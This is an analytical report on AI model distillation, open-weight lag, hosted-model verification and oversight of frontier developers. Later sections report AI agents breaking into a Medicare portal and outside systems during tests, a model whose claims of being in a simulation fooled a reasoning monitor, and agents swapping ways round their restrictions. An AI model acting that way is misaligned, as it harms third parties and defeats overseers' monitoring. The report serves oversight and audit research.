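Anthropic's October estimate that its new methods had cut copying by 90 to 99% refers only to reasoning tokens. In *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, the company describes a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of these tokens that copiers extracted. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and compared the strength of the new system to that of its safeguards against biological weapons.

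A fall in extracted tokens does not measure how much worse the resulting copies are. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test such defences too early, immediately after the student has learned from the teacher. A real copier would continue with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. The student may need the teacher only for a rough approach to a problem, and can improve the details by practising.

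In their experiments, simple attacks using data anyone could easily get from current APIs improved student models' reasoning as much as attacks that recovered the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for a copier to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. Many summaries and detailed answers would reveal that much.

OpenAI's results suggest otherwise. According to O'Shei, full traces still had an advantage over summaries in the company's tests after a light amount of reinforcement learning. But because OpenAI used so little, and on different tasks, both results may be correct. In that case, hiding traces would make copying more expensive, since the copier would need more computing power to make up for the missing detail, but the copier could still acquire the skill.

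Testing how well the October measures work would require training a student model on everything a copier can still collect, including answers, grades, invented reasoning and resold transcripts, and then continuing with reinforcement learning. The student's scores would indicate how much ability a copier can still obtain, which a count of extracted tokens cannot measure.

Blocking copiers can also cost a host money, because many of them are paying customers. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba had brought in five cents, blocking them all would have cost Anthropic about $7.6 million in sales. The loss would be smaller if some of the copiers used stolen cards and keys or cheap subscriptions. A host has a commercial reason to accept that loss, because a successful copy could take many more customers from it. That incentive is weaker when the host only suspects a large customer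 of copying and might be wrong.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Hosting restricts access to an ability only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. Researchers usually estimate how long that takes by comparing dates. For example, if the best closed model first scored 70% on a test in January and an open-weight model matched it in September, the lag on that test was eight months.

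Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI that found a lag of 5 to 22 months. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues gave a range of 6 to 12 months, but they relied on estimates from 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and found an average lag of about three months. Three to 12 months is therefore a reasonable working range, though it describes the recent past better than the end of 2026.

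Benchmarks can make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can train for well-known tests, and a distilled model will do best on the kinds of task its makers copied. Measuring the gap from a closed model's public release also leaves out any time the developer spent using it privately before then. But an average score can hide a particular skill that has already spread. Kimi K2.7, for example, matched Fable 5 on the software flaws behind the June shutdown.

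It is uncertain how much of the catching up depends on copying. Anthropic believes that the laboratories it accused owe a significant part of their rapid progress to American models. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefit can accumulate, since a better model is also a better starting point for developing the next one. But Chinese companies also do their own research. If the October measures have removed most of the copied reasoning, open-weight models should begin to fall further behind. If the lag stays the same, either copying mattered less than Anthropic thought or the copiers have found other methods.

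### What a delay is worth

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer gives selected defenders access two months before the public, roughly the interval between Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5. An open-weight model matches it six months after the public release.

| Month | What happens | What attackers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selected defenders begin to search their software | Use the model only through a leak or a stolen account |
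| 2 | The public gains access through an API with safeguards | Try jailbreaks that the host can log and block; begin to copy answers |
| 8 | A comparable open-weight model appears | Run it privately without filters, logs or bans |

The protection against people who want to use the ability privately ends at month 8, however well the developer guards its weights. What matters is how much the defenders have done by then. If they need *r* months to find, repair and install fixes, their margin is

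*m* = *h* + *L* − *r*

where *h* is their head start and *L* is the lag after public release. With a head start of two months, a lag of six and repairs that take five, they finish three months early. If the lag is only three months, they finish just in time. Without the head start, they would be exposed for two months.

The calculation assumes that defenders use the time. Project Glasswing's partners found flaws, but attackers can still use a flaw until the software's users install the fix, which may take years at a hospital with old equipment. Delay also helps less against some other dangers. A software company can issue a fix within days of learning of a flaw, whereas preparing for a new biological threat may require vaccines, laboratories and stockpiles that nobody can build in six months.

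Delaying the release of open weights also delays their benefits. Casper and colleagues point out that open weights let people study and adapt models without a company's permission and spread power more widely. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Özcan and colleagues expect economic benefits too, but they infer these mainly from studies of open science and open-source software because there is little direct evidence for advanced AI.

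The main argument for waiting is that publication is permanent. When a version of GPT-4o released in April 2025 flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have recalled. They also report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users adapted Meta's models for military purposes despite a licence that prohibited it.

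Özcan and colleagues propose deciding model by model, with a developer publishing the weights once it has credible evidence that it can control the main risks. The developer could then use a delay for testing as well as for repairs. Someone would also have to decide when the evidence is good enough, and a company that earns money from private access has a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

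Developers could also remove dangerous material from an open-weight model's training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. In one, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering is also less promising for hacking, because attacking and defending software require much of the same knowledge. Even where filtering works, someone with the weights could try to teach the model the missing material, including by training it on answers from a hosted model whose safeguards had failed.

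## What customers cannot check

A host that suspects a customer of copying its model can read the customer's requests, compare them with those from other accounts and restrict what it sends back. Customers cannot inspect the host in the same way, so they have to trust it about which model produced a reply, the numerical precision it ran at, the hidden instructions it was given and the number of tokens it used.

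All four affect what the customer gets for the money. Precision is the number of bits a host uses to store each weight. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. Hidden instructions can also change a model's behaviour in important ways. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the Claude app's system prompt. A business that uses the same weights through the API writes its own system prompt, so it may not get the same behaviour.

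### Two conditions for an honest service

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity with two conditions that must hold for every request *x* in the customer's work. The model condition is

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*∗(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

where *M*∗ is the model in the contract and *S* is whatever actually answers. *S*(*x*) and *M*∗(*x*) are the probabilities of every complete output, including hidden reasoning, under the published settings. *D* is a measure of distance that the two sides agree on, and *ε* is a small allowance for harmless differences in rounding between machines. The billing condition is

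*c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*))

where *τ*(*x*) is the number of tokens the service really used, *π* is the published price formula and *c* is the amount charged.

Suppose a bank asks whether a payment looks fraudulent. The contracted model would answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, but the host has substituted a cheaper model that answers "yes" only 70% of the time. The largest difference in the probability of any outcome, *D*, is 0.2. The allowance is 0.01, so the host has clearly breached the model condition. But a single "no" doesn't prove the swap, because the contracted model would also answer "no" 10% of the time. If the bank knew the correct rate, it could usually detect the swap by asking about 20 times. If the host swapped the model for only one request in ten, the rate of "no" would rise from 10% to 12%, and the bank would need to ask about 1,500 times.

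For the bill, suppose a service charges $50 per million output tokens, as Claude Fable 5 did at launch, and a reply contains 500 visible tokens. A dishonest host can overcharge in two ways:

| | Hidden tokens the model wrote | Hidden tokens on the bill | Charge | Condition breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest service | 5,000 | 5,000 | 27.5 cents | None |
| Inflated count | 5,000 | 6,500 | 35 cents | Billing |
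| Unnecessary reasoning | 6,500 | 6,500 | 35 cents | Model |

In the last case, the bill is accurate, but the contracted model would not have written the extra 1,500 tokens. The customer sees the same 500 tokens in every case.

### Audits of open-weight models and resellers

Customers can test the model condition if the weights are public, because they can run the original themselves and compare its answers with the host's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test. It resembles the detector that Liu, Guo and Dong designed to find copiers, except that the customer uses it on the host. The test checks whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from the same source do. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match.

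In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, so the team accepted either as honest when auditing real services.

That audit, done in the summer of 2024, covered 31 endpoints, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test, and on one task the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which passed every test, but the team did not share the research with any of the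 companies before publication.

An endpoint could fail the test because the company had swapped the model, but also because it had rounded the weights too heavily, added a watermark or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. Still, more than a third of the endpoints differed from the original, and most of the companies had disclosed nothing that would explain a difference. The name of an open-weight model was therefore a poor guarantee of what a customer would get, at least in 2024.

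Resellers of closed models have done worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not sell them. These services resemble the transfer stations that Chinese laboratories use to reach Claude. The researchers identified 17 shadow APIs and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official service. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs.

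Zhang and colleagues found that 187 academic papers had used these services, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed venues. The endpoints sometimes appeared safer than the official models on safety tests and sometimes less safe. A researcher who used one could therefore report that a model was safer than it was, or that an attack worked when it would fail on the official model. The team cautions that its identification of the substitutes is probabilistic and does not prove that the sellers intended to deceive.

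The study also used the developers' own APIs as the standard of comparison without verifying them. Outsiders cannot run Claude or GPT themselves for a reference sample, so Gao's method can only compare such a service's answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change, but not whether the original answers came from the advertised model.

Newer audits are designed to detect more from text alone, but they do not reliably distinguish dishonesty from ordinary configuration changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a method for services that pass requests to several models. The method flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model and only 8% of small changes to the temperature setting. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the model stayed the same and only its reasoning effort changed, between minimum and high. An alarm is therefore a good reason to question a host,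 but it is weak evidence that the host swapped the model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) explains why auditors have trouble telling honest providers from those that substitute another model. Honest providers choose their own sampling settings, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference setup will mistake some of these choices for substitution. The paper's method looks for hosts that save money by using a different model for a minority of requests, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead describes a way to check a hosted model's identity from its reasoning summaries, with an auditor's help.

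A determined host can also cheat on the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine model, or randomly mix its answers with those of a substitute model. An audit is more convincing if its prompts look like the customer's normal work and come from an ordinary account.

### Changes that hosts admitted later

Frontier hosts have admitted several drops in quality, and customers noticed each one first. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and discovered three separate infrastructure bugs. On its status page *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told customers on September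 12 that it had found the causes, and linked to the full explanation on September 17, about six weeks after the first complaints.

Anthropic said in its explanation of the bugs that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Nothing public contradicts this, but customers could not have told from the replies whether quality had dropped because of bugs or deliberate cost-cutting.

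The same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, a blog post by ice-ice-bear (2026), summarises the company's account of a month of complaints. Anthropic had changed default settings without announcing it, introduced a caching bug and added a line to the system prompt that lowered scores on an evaluation by 3%. The weights and the main API were unaffected, so a customer who tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code had become worse. An audit therefore has to test the product that people use.

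### The cost of hidden tokens

Customers pay for reasoning they cannot read, and it can be most of the bill. *CoIn* (2025) reports that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by ten to one or more. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes an evaluation run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60% of the cost, or about $40,000. If a host overstated the number of hidden tokens by 30%, the customer could lose more than $12,000. This loss is hypothetical and is not evidence that OpenAI overcharged anyone.

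The same work proposes PALACE, a way for customers to check such bills. It trains software to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer. Customers can use it without the host's help or extra requests. But the length of a model's reasoning can vary widely between attempts at the same problem, so the estimates are more useful for spotting persistent overcharging across many bills than for disputing a single bill.

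Agents add more charges that are hard to check. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a service may call several models and tools to produce one answer. A host could bill for calls that did not happen, or use a cheaper model or tool for some of the steps. A customer would need a record of each step to dispute the total, and that record could also help a competitor copy the service.

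### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Hosts also substitute one model for another deliberately, as a safeguard. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer these requests instead, that users would be told each time, and that this affected less than 5% of sessions. This is compatible with the model condition if the contract specifies that some requests will go to another model.

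How customers learn of a switch depends on how they use the service. Anthropic's apps show a notice naming the model that answered. The main API by default blocks the request and returns a category of reason, according to Anthropic's system card. Developers can choose automatic switching instead, and the response then records any switch. An unattended program may stop if its developer has not planned for a block.

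Only the fourth safeguard, against helping to develop frontier language models, at first worked without notifying customers. According to the system card's original account, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction) or using a small set of extra weights. Customers would still have seen the name Fable 5.

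Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used the service as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. The share would be smaller for heavy users, which AI developers probably are, but the overall figure understated the safeguard's importance to the people it targeted.

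*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI safety experts as well as open-source researchers criticized the limits. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model without being told. Anthropic had disclosed the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page document. By June 11, it had replaced them with a visible switch to an Opus model.

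OpenAI's switching became visible more gradually. In September 2025 it began testing a system that moved ChatGPT conversations on sensitive or emotional topics to another model, one message at a time. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, as saying it would tell users which model was active "when asked". Few people would think to ask unless they already suspected a switch. By October, a note naming the model sometimes appeared under replies from the other model, and a user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) quoted OpenAI's explanation of it.

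OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, went through a similar change. The Hacker News post *Ask HN* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, a paying customer noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI attributed such switches to cybersecurity checks and promised notices. By April, both an in-product notice and the model field in the logs showed the switch, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells users when a request needs additional safety checks and offers to retry it with a faster, possibly less capable model.

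### What wrongly flagged users lose

People whose harmless requests trigger a filter lose access to the model they chose. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so biologists got little benefit from a model that Anthropic advertised partly for its scientific ability. Anthropic later narrowed the filter and planned a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access. After Anthropic made its fourth safeguard visible, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might get more false positives while the company refined the filters.

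Vaughan (2026) reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI's Codex may send all of an account's requests to a weaker model until the user resolves the flags or the restriction ends. A programmer whose security tests look like an attack could therefore lose the stronger model for unrelated work too. Vaughan also reports that the weaker model for GPT-5.6 Sol was still GPT-5.2 by July 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that legitimate activity may occasionally trigger a flag, and that users can verify their identity to keep access to advanced capabilities.

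These drawbacks may be reasonable for a model that could help with a serious attack, but they are much easier to bear if the host tells customers when it has intervened. A biologist then knows to use another product or apply for an exemption, and a company can count how often the filter interrupts its staff. Without a notice, they may blame their own prompts or trust an answer that the host has deliberately made worse.

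In their joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the copiers gain less from them. A copier who sees a refusal knows to switch accounts, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may train on it and damage the copy. This is the best argument for secrecy in this case. But the agencies also say that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures, so the intended targets may notice the change while an honest customer does not.

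Honest customers could also show the signs of copying that the agencies list. For example, a start-up with a deadline may use its full allowance on the first day. If a host with a million business accounts wrongly suspected one in a thousand, 1,000 customers would pay for altered answers without knowing they had anything to appeal. A safer response is to refuse the request or openly pass it to a weaker model, which was Anthropic's stated policy for distillation at Fable 5's launch.

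Outside testers are especially likely to look like copiers, since both send large numbers of difficult, similar prompts about one skill. If the host secretly alters the answers, the tester may conclude that the model is less capable or less dangerous than it is. A visible switch to Opus 4.8 causes less trouble, because the tester can separate its answers from Fable 5's. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 wherever the filters trigger, so a low score on hacking mostly measures the filters and is weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

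### What would let customers check

In Zhou and colleagues' survey, statistical tests are the only checks on the model condition that customers can run without the host's help. Stronger methods require the host to produce evidence while it generates the reply. In one of them, TOPLOC, the host calculates short codes from the model's activations and commits to them along with the reply. The codes are locality-sensitive hashes, so slightly different activations produce similar codes. A verifier repeats the calculation and compares the codes, which detects a different model, prompt or precision while allowing for small rounding differences.

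A verifier has to run the same model to repeat the calculation. This works for open-weight models, which anyone can run. For a closed model, the host would have to give an auditor access to the weights on a machine that neither of them could misuse, and customers would then rely on the auditor.

*CoIn* addresses the billing condition without showing customers the hidden reasoning. The host calculates a fingerprint for each hidden token, then builds a hash tree by repeatedly combining the fingerprints in pairs until a single code remains. The host commits to this code, and the customer picks a few fingerprints at random and checks that they belong to the tree. For 4,096 tokens, each check takes 12 steps, because 4,096 is 2¹². The host cannot add tokens to the bill afterwards without changing the final code.

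A host could still fill the tree with easily produced, irrelevant text, so CoIn also checks whether the hidden tokens are related in meaning to the question and answer. Its detection rate reached 94.7% in tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that the host still has to cooperate, and that even a correct count does not show that the contracted model wrote the tokens.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger guarantee, because they let a host prove that it performed a particular calculation with particular weights without revealing the weights. An early system needed 41 minutes for each prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, according to Gao and colleagues. A later one, zkLLM, handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes per proof, which is still far too slow for routine use. At 15 minutes each, a service with a million requests a day would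 need more than 10,000 machines running constantly to produce the proofs, even for a model of that size. A host could reduce the work by proving only a random sample of its replies, provided the customer chose the sample and the host could not predict it.

Attested hardware, whose chip signs a statement of what software is running, is closer to practical use because it slows most queries only slightly. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple's devices, combines attestation with software that keeps no data after a request. Apple also publishes the software images so that outsiders can examine the code the attestation refers to. Otherwise, a customer would know only that the machine was running some unknown program.

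A frontier host could also include a hash of its weights in the attestation, which would let a customer confirm that the same model answered today as yesterday. If an independent evaluator had recorded the hash during testing, the customer would also know that this was the model tested. The host would not have to reveal the weights, and it could let an auditor inspect the serving software instead of publishing it. The guarantee would still depend on the chip's resistance to attack and on a system that lets customers verify signatures from different manufacturers.

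The main obstacle is that customers cannot impose any of this. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider and found that customers could adopt none of them without the provider's cooperation. Of the 20 defences of any kind against the provider, customers could deploy only six by themselves. Five disguise private information in prompts, and the sixth is Gao's statistical test. The survey also compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act. None requires a host to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used.

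In 2026, the information Anthropic and OpenAI documented for customers was mostly labels and notices. Their services can report the model's name, the reason for a block and any switch to another model, and Anthropic publishes explanations of some faults. These are useful if the host is honest and its systems work, but they are the host's own statements, which a dishonest host could falsify. Anthropic's prototype for checking that replies come from a specific set of weights could provide better evidence, but the company built it to detect theft and keeps the results internal.

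Customers who depend on a closed model can still protect themselves somewhat by keeping a private set of prompts drawn from their own work, running them regularly through the same product their staff use, and recording the answers, token counts and model names. A sudden change would give them grounds to question the host or move to another one, but they could not tell from it whether the cause was a bug, a new safeguard or a cheaper model.

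## What evaluators and governments cannot see

Customers see the replies they pay for, but much of a frontier developer's work with its models never reaches a customer. The developer trains a model for months, tests unfinished versions, and lets its own staff and AI agents use unreleased ones. The only full record of this work is in the developer's logs, so evaluators and governments usually hear of a problem only if the developer notices it and decides to tell them.

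### Models at work inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, often before release and sometimes without any release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public. An internal agent may have access to code, training data and many processors, and it may run without the filters that customers encounter. If it makes a mistake or pursues the wrong goal, there are no customers to report the problem.

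In February and March 2026, the American nonprofit METR ran a pilot exercise on the risks from agents that AI developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that they hide from customers. METR said it had left out almost nothing important to its conclusions. However, the exercise covered one month, and participation was voluntary.

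The pace of progress inside a company is also hard to judge from outside. Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a speed-up of more than two was plausible. The public statement accurately summarised the central estimate but left out this uncertainty, which a government trying to predict when much stronger models would arrive would have wanted to know about.

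### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

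*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient records, personal information or credentials. The direct harm was therefore probably small, but that assessment relies largely on OpenAI's own review.

An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal on June 18, American time. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 84 days later according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). For roughly the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, after other OpenAI models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during tests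 in July. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by August 12.

OpenAI then waited another four weeks before telling Australia. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. During the delay, Services Australia did not know about the flaw and so could not repair it. Its staff confirmed on September 15 that the vulnerability existed, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it too.

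The government was also slow. OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. A faster warning would have helped only if it had reached someone who could act on it. But the longest part of the delay came before the email, when OpenAI had the evidence and nobody in Australia knew to ask for it.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

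Anthropic had similar trouble finding out what its own models had done. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, each recording everything a model read, wrote and did during one run. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, and it encouraged other laboratories to look for similar cases.

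In the tests, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had caused this. One of the three models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. It was about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, and it broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise.

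The first search had missed a case. In August, collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to notice another set of tests with internet access. These included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review these, so Anthropic had Claude do it. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

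Only Anthropic could have run this search, because only it had the transcripts. Inspecting a random sample would not have been enough. The four incidents involved seven runs, so someone who read a random 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 0.15% chance of seeing any of those runs.

The host's own search has weaknesses too. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Other monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught the behaviour. To check the result of the large search, an outsider would need to know which monitor Anthropic had used and, ideally, try a different one on the same transcripts.

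Outsiders can occasionally discover such behaviour. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the research group Nightingale found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Nightingale could find the posts only because the wiki was public, and could not have seen the same behaviour on OpenAI's own network.

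### Misuse by people with privileged access

A host can ban customers who misuse its models, but its own staff may face fewer restrictions. Suppose a few managers used an unreleased model to break into a competitor's network or run a covert political campaign. The victims might see the attack, but they could not connect it to a model they did not know existed. If the same managers controlled the logs, even other employees might not find out. No public evidence shows that anyone at a frontier developer has done this, but outsiders have no reliable way to rule it out.

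A failure at Anthropic shows how poor the records can be. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons filters did not run on traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. The raw transcripts still existed, but no one would think to search them without knowing about the problem. A developer can thus overlook a large group of people with unusual access for almost a year, though this does not mean that many of the contractors asked for help with weapons.

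Developers can reply that secrecy also protects the public. The fewer people who know where an unreleased model runs and how staff reach it, the harder the model is to steal. Opening internal systems to evaluators also creates more accounts for an attacker to hijack. The risk is real, since the online group that reached Claude Mythos Preview in April had help from someone working for an evaluation contractor.

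But a developer can keep these details secret, including a model's network address, and still tell a government that the model exists, how it performed in safety tests and what the company uses it for. None of these facts help a thief copy the weights. The controls against theft can also limit misuse, because requiring a second person's approval and keeping a log that staff cannot alter make it harder for anyone to use a model secretly. These controls restrain the company's leaders only if someone who does not report to them can read the log.

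### Why testing from outside misses flaws

For years, developers have let outsiders test some models before release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) gave the first full statement of why this is not enough. It argues that auditors also need access to a model's internals and to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed it.

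Safeguards can hide a model's abilities from evaluators. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, the evaluator cannot tell whether it could have helped without the safeguards. A thief who removed the refusals would soon learn whether it could. The host can provide a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and turn off the filters around it. The evaluator can then measure the underlying ability much better, even without seeing the model's internals. Fine-tuning can reveal still more, because some abilities appear only after a little extra training.

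Another problem is that an evaluator can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An evaluator who runs *n* tests without a failure can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests, that limit is about 0.03%, which would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day on a service with 10 million similar daily requests. Real use also differs from the tests, so the true rate could be higher.

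Log-probabilities can help when the behaviour depends on a short answer. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a dangerous option, an evaluator might need tens of thousands of attempts to measure that chance from replies alone. An evaluator who can see the log-probability, about −9.2, needs only a single request. This works less well for long tasks, where the dangerous outcome may depend on hundreds of separate choices.

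Tests are especially likely to miss some flaws. A model might misbehave only after a particular phrase that no evaluator would guess, or behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Deeper access can reveal more, as in Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this as evidence that it believed so. The company later restarted the model from points in the middle of the run and changed the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 still took harmful actions when the signs that the internet was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found weak evidence that its statements sometimes did not match its internal state.

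Anthropic therefore revised its explanation from a mainly operational failure to a fault in the model's behaviour. An evaluator with only the model's final answers could not have made that correction.

Evaluators can be short of time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rushed evaluator may miss a dangerous ability or mistake the result of a faulty test for one. More time and information about the model reduce both kinds of error.

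Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. The second requires more private information and covers the whole company. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit if companies needed more of them. Still, their admission that auditors cannot yet detect a determined deception is a reason not to rely too much on audits.

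### Ways to give access without giving away the weights

A research API gives approved evaluators more access than the public API does. The host might return log-probabilities and activations, turn off the filters or let the evaluator fine-tune a copy, while keeping the weights on its own machines. Many evaluators can work this way at once, including those who cannot travel to the company. Evaluators still have to trust that the host has supplied the right model, and they can test only what the interface exposes. Because the users are few, known and bound by contract, there is less risk that someone will use the log-probabilities to work out the model's design.

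On-site review suits documents, logs and interviews better. The evaluator works on the company's equipment, which makes it harder to take files away, and can ask staff why a test produced an odd result. Other industries use reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts for similar work. However, on-site review takes staff time, few evaluators can take part, and an evaluator who reviews several companies may accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

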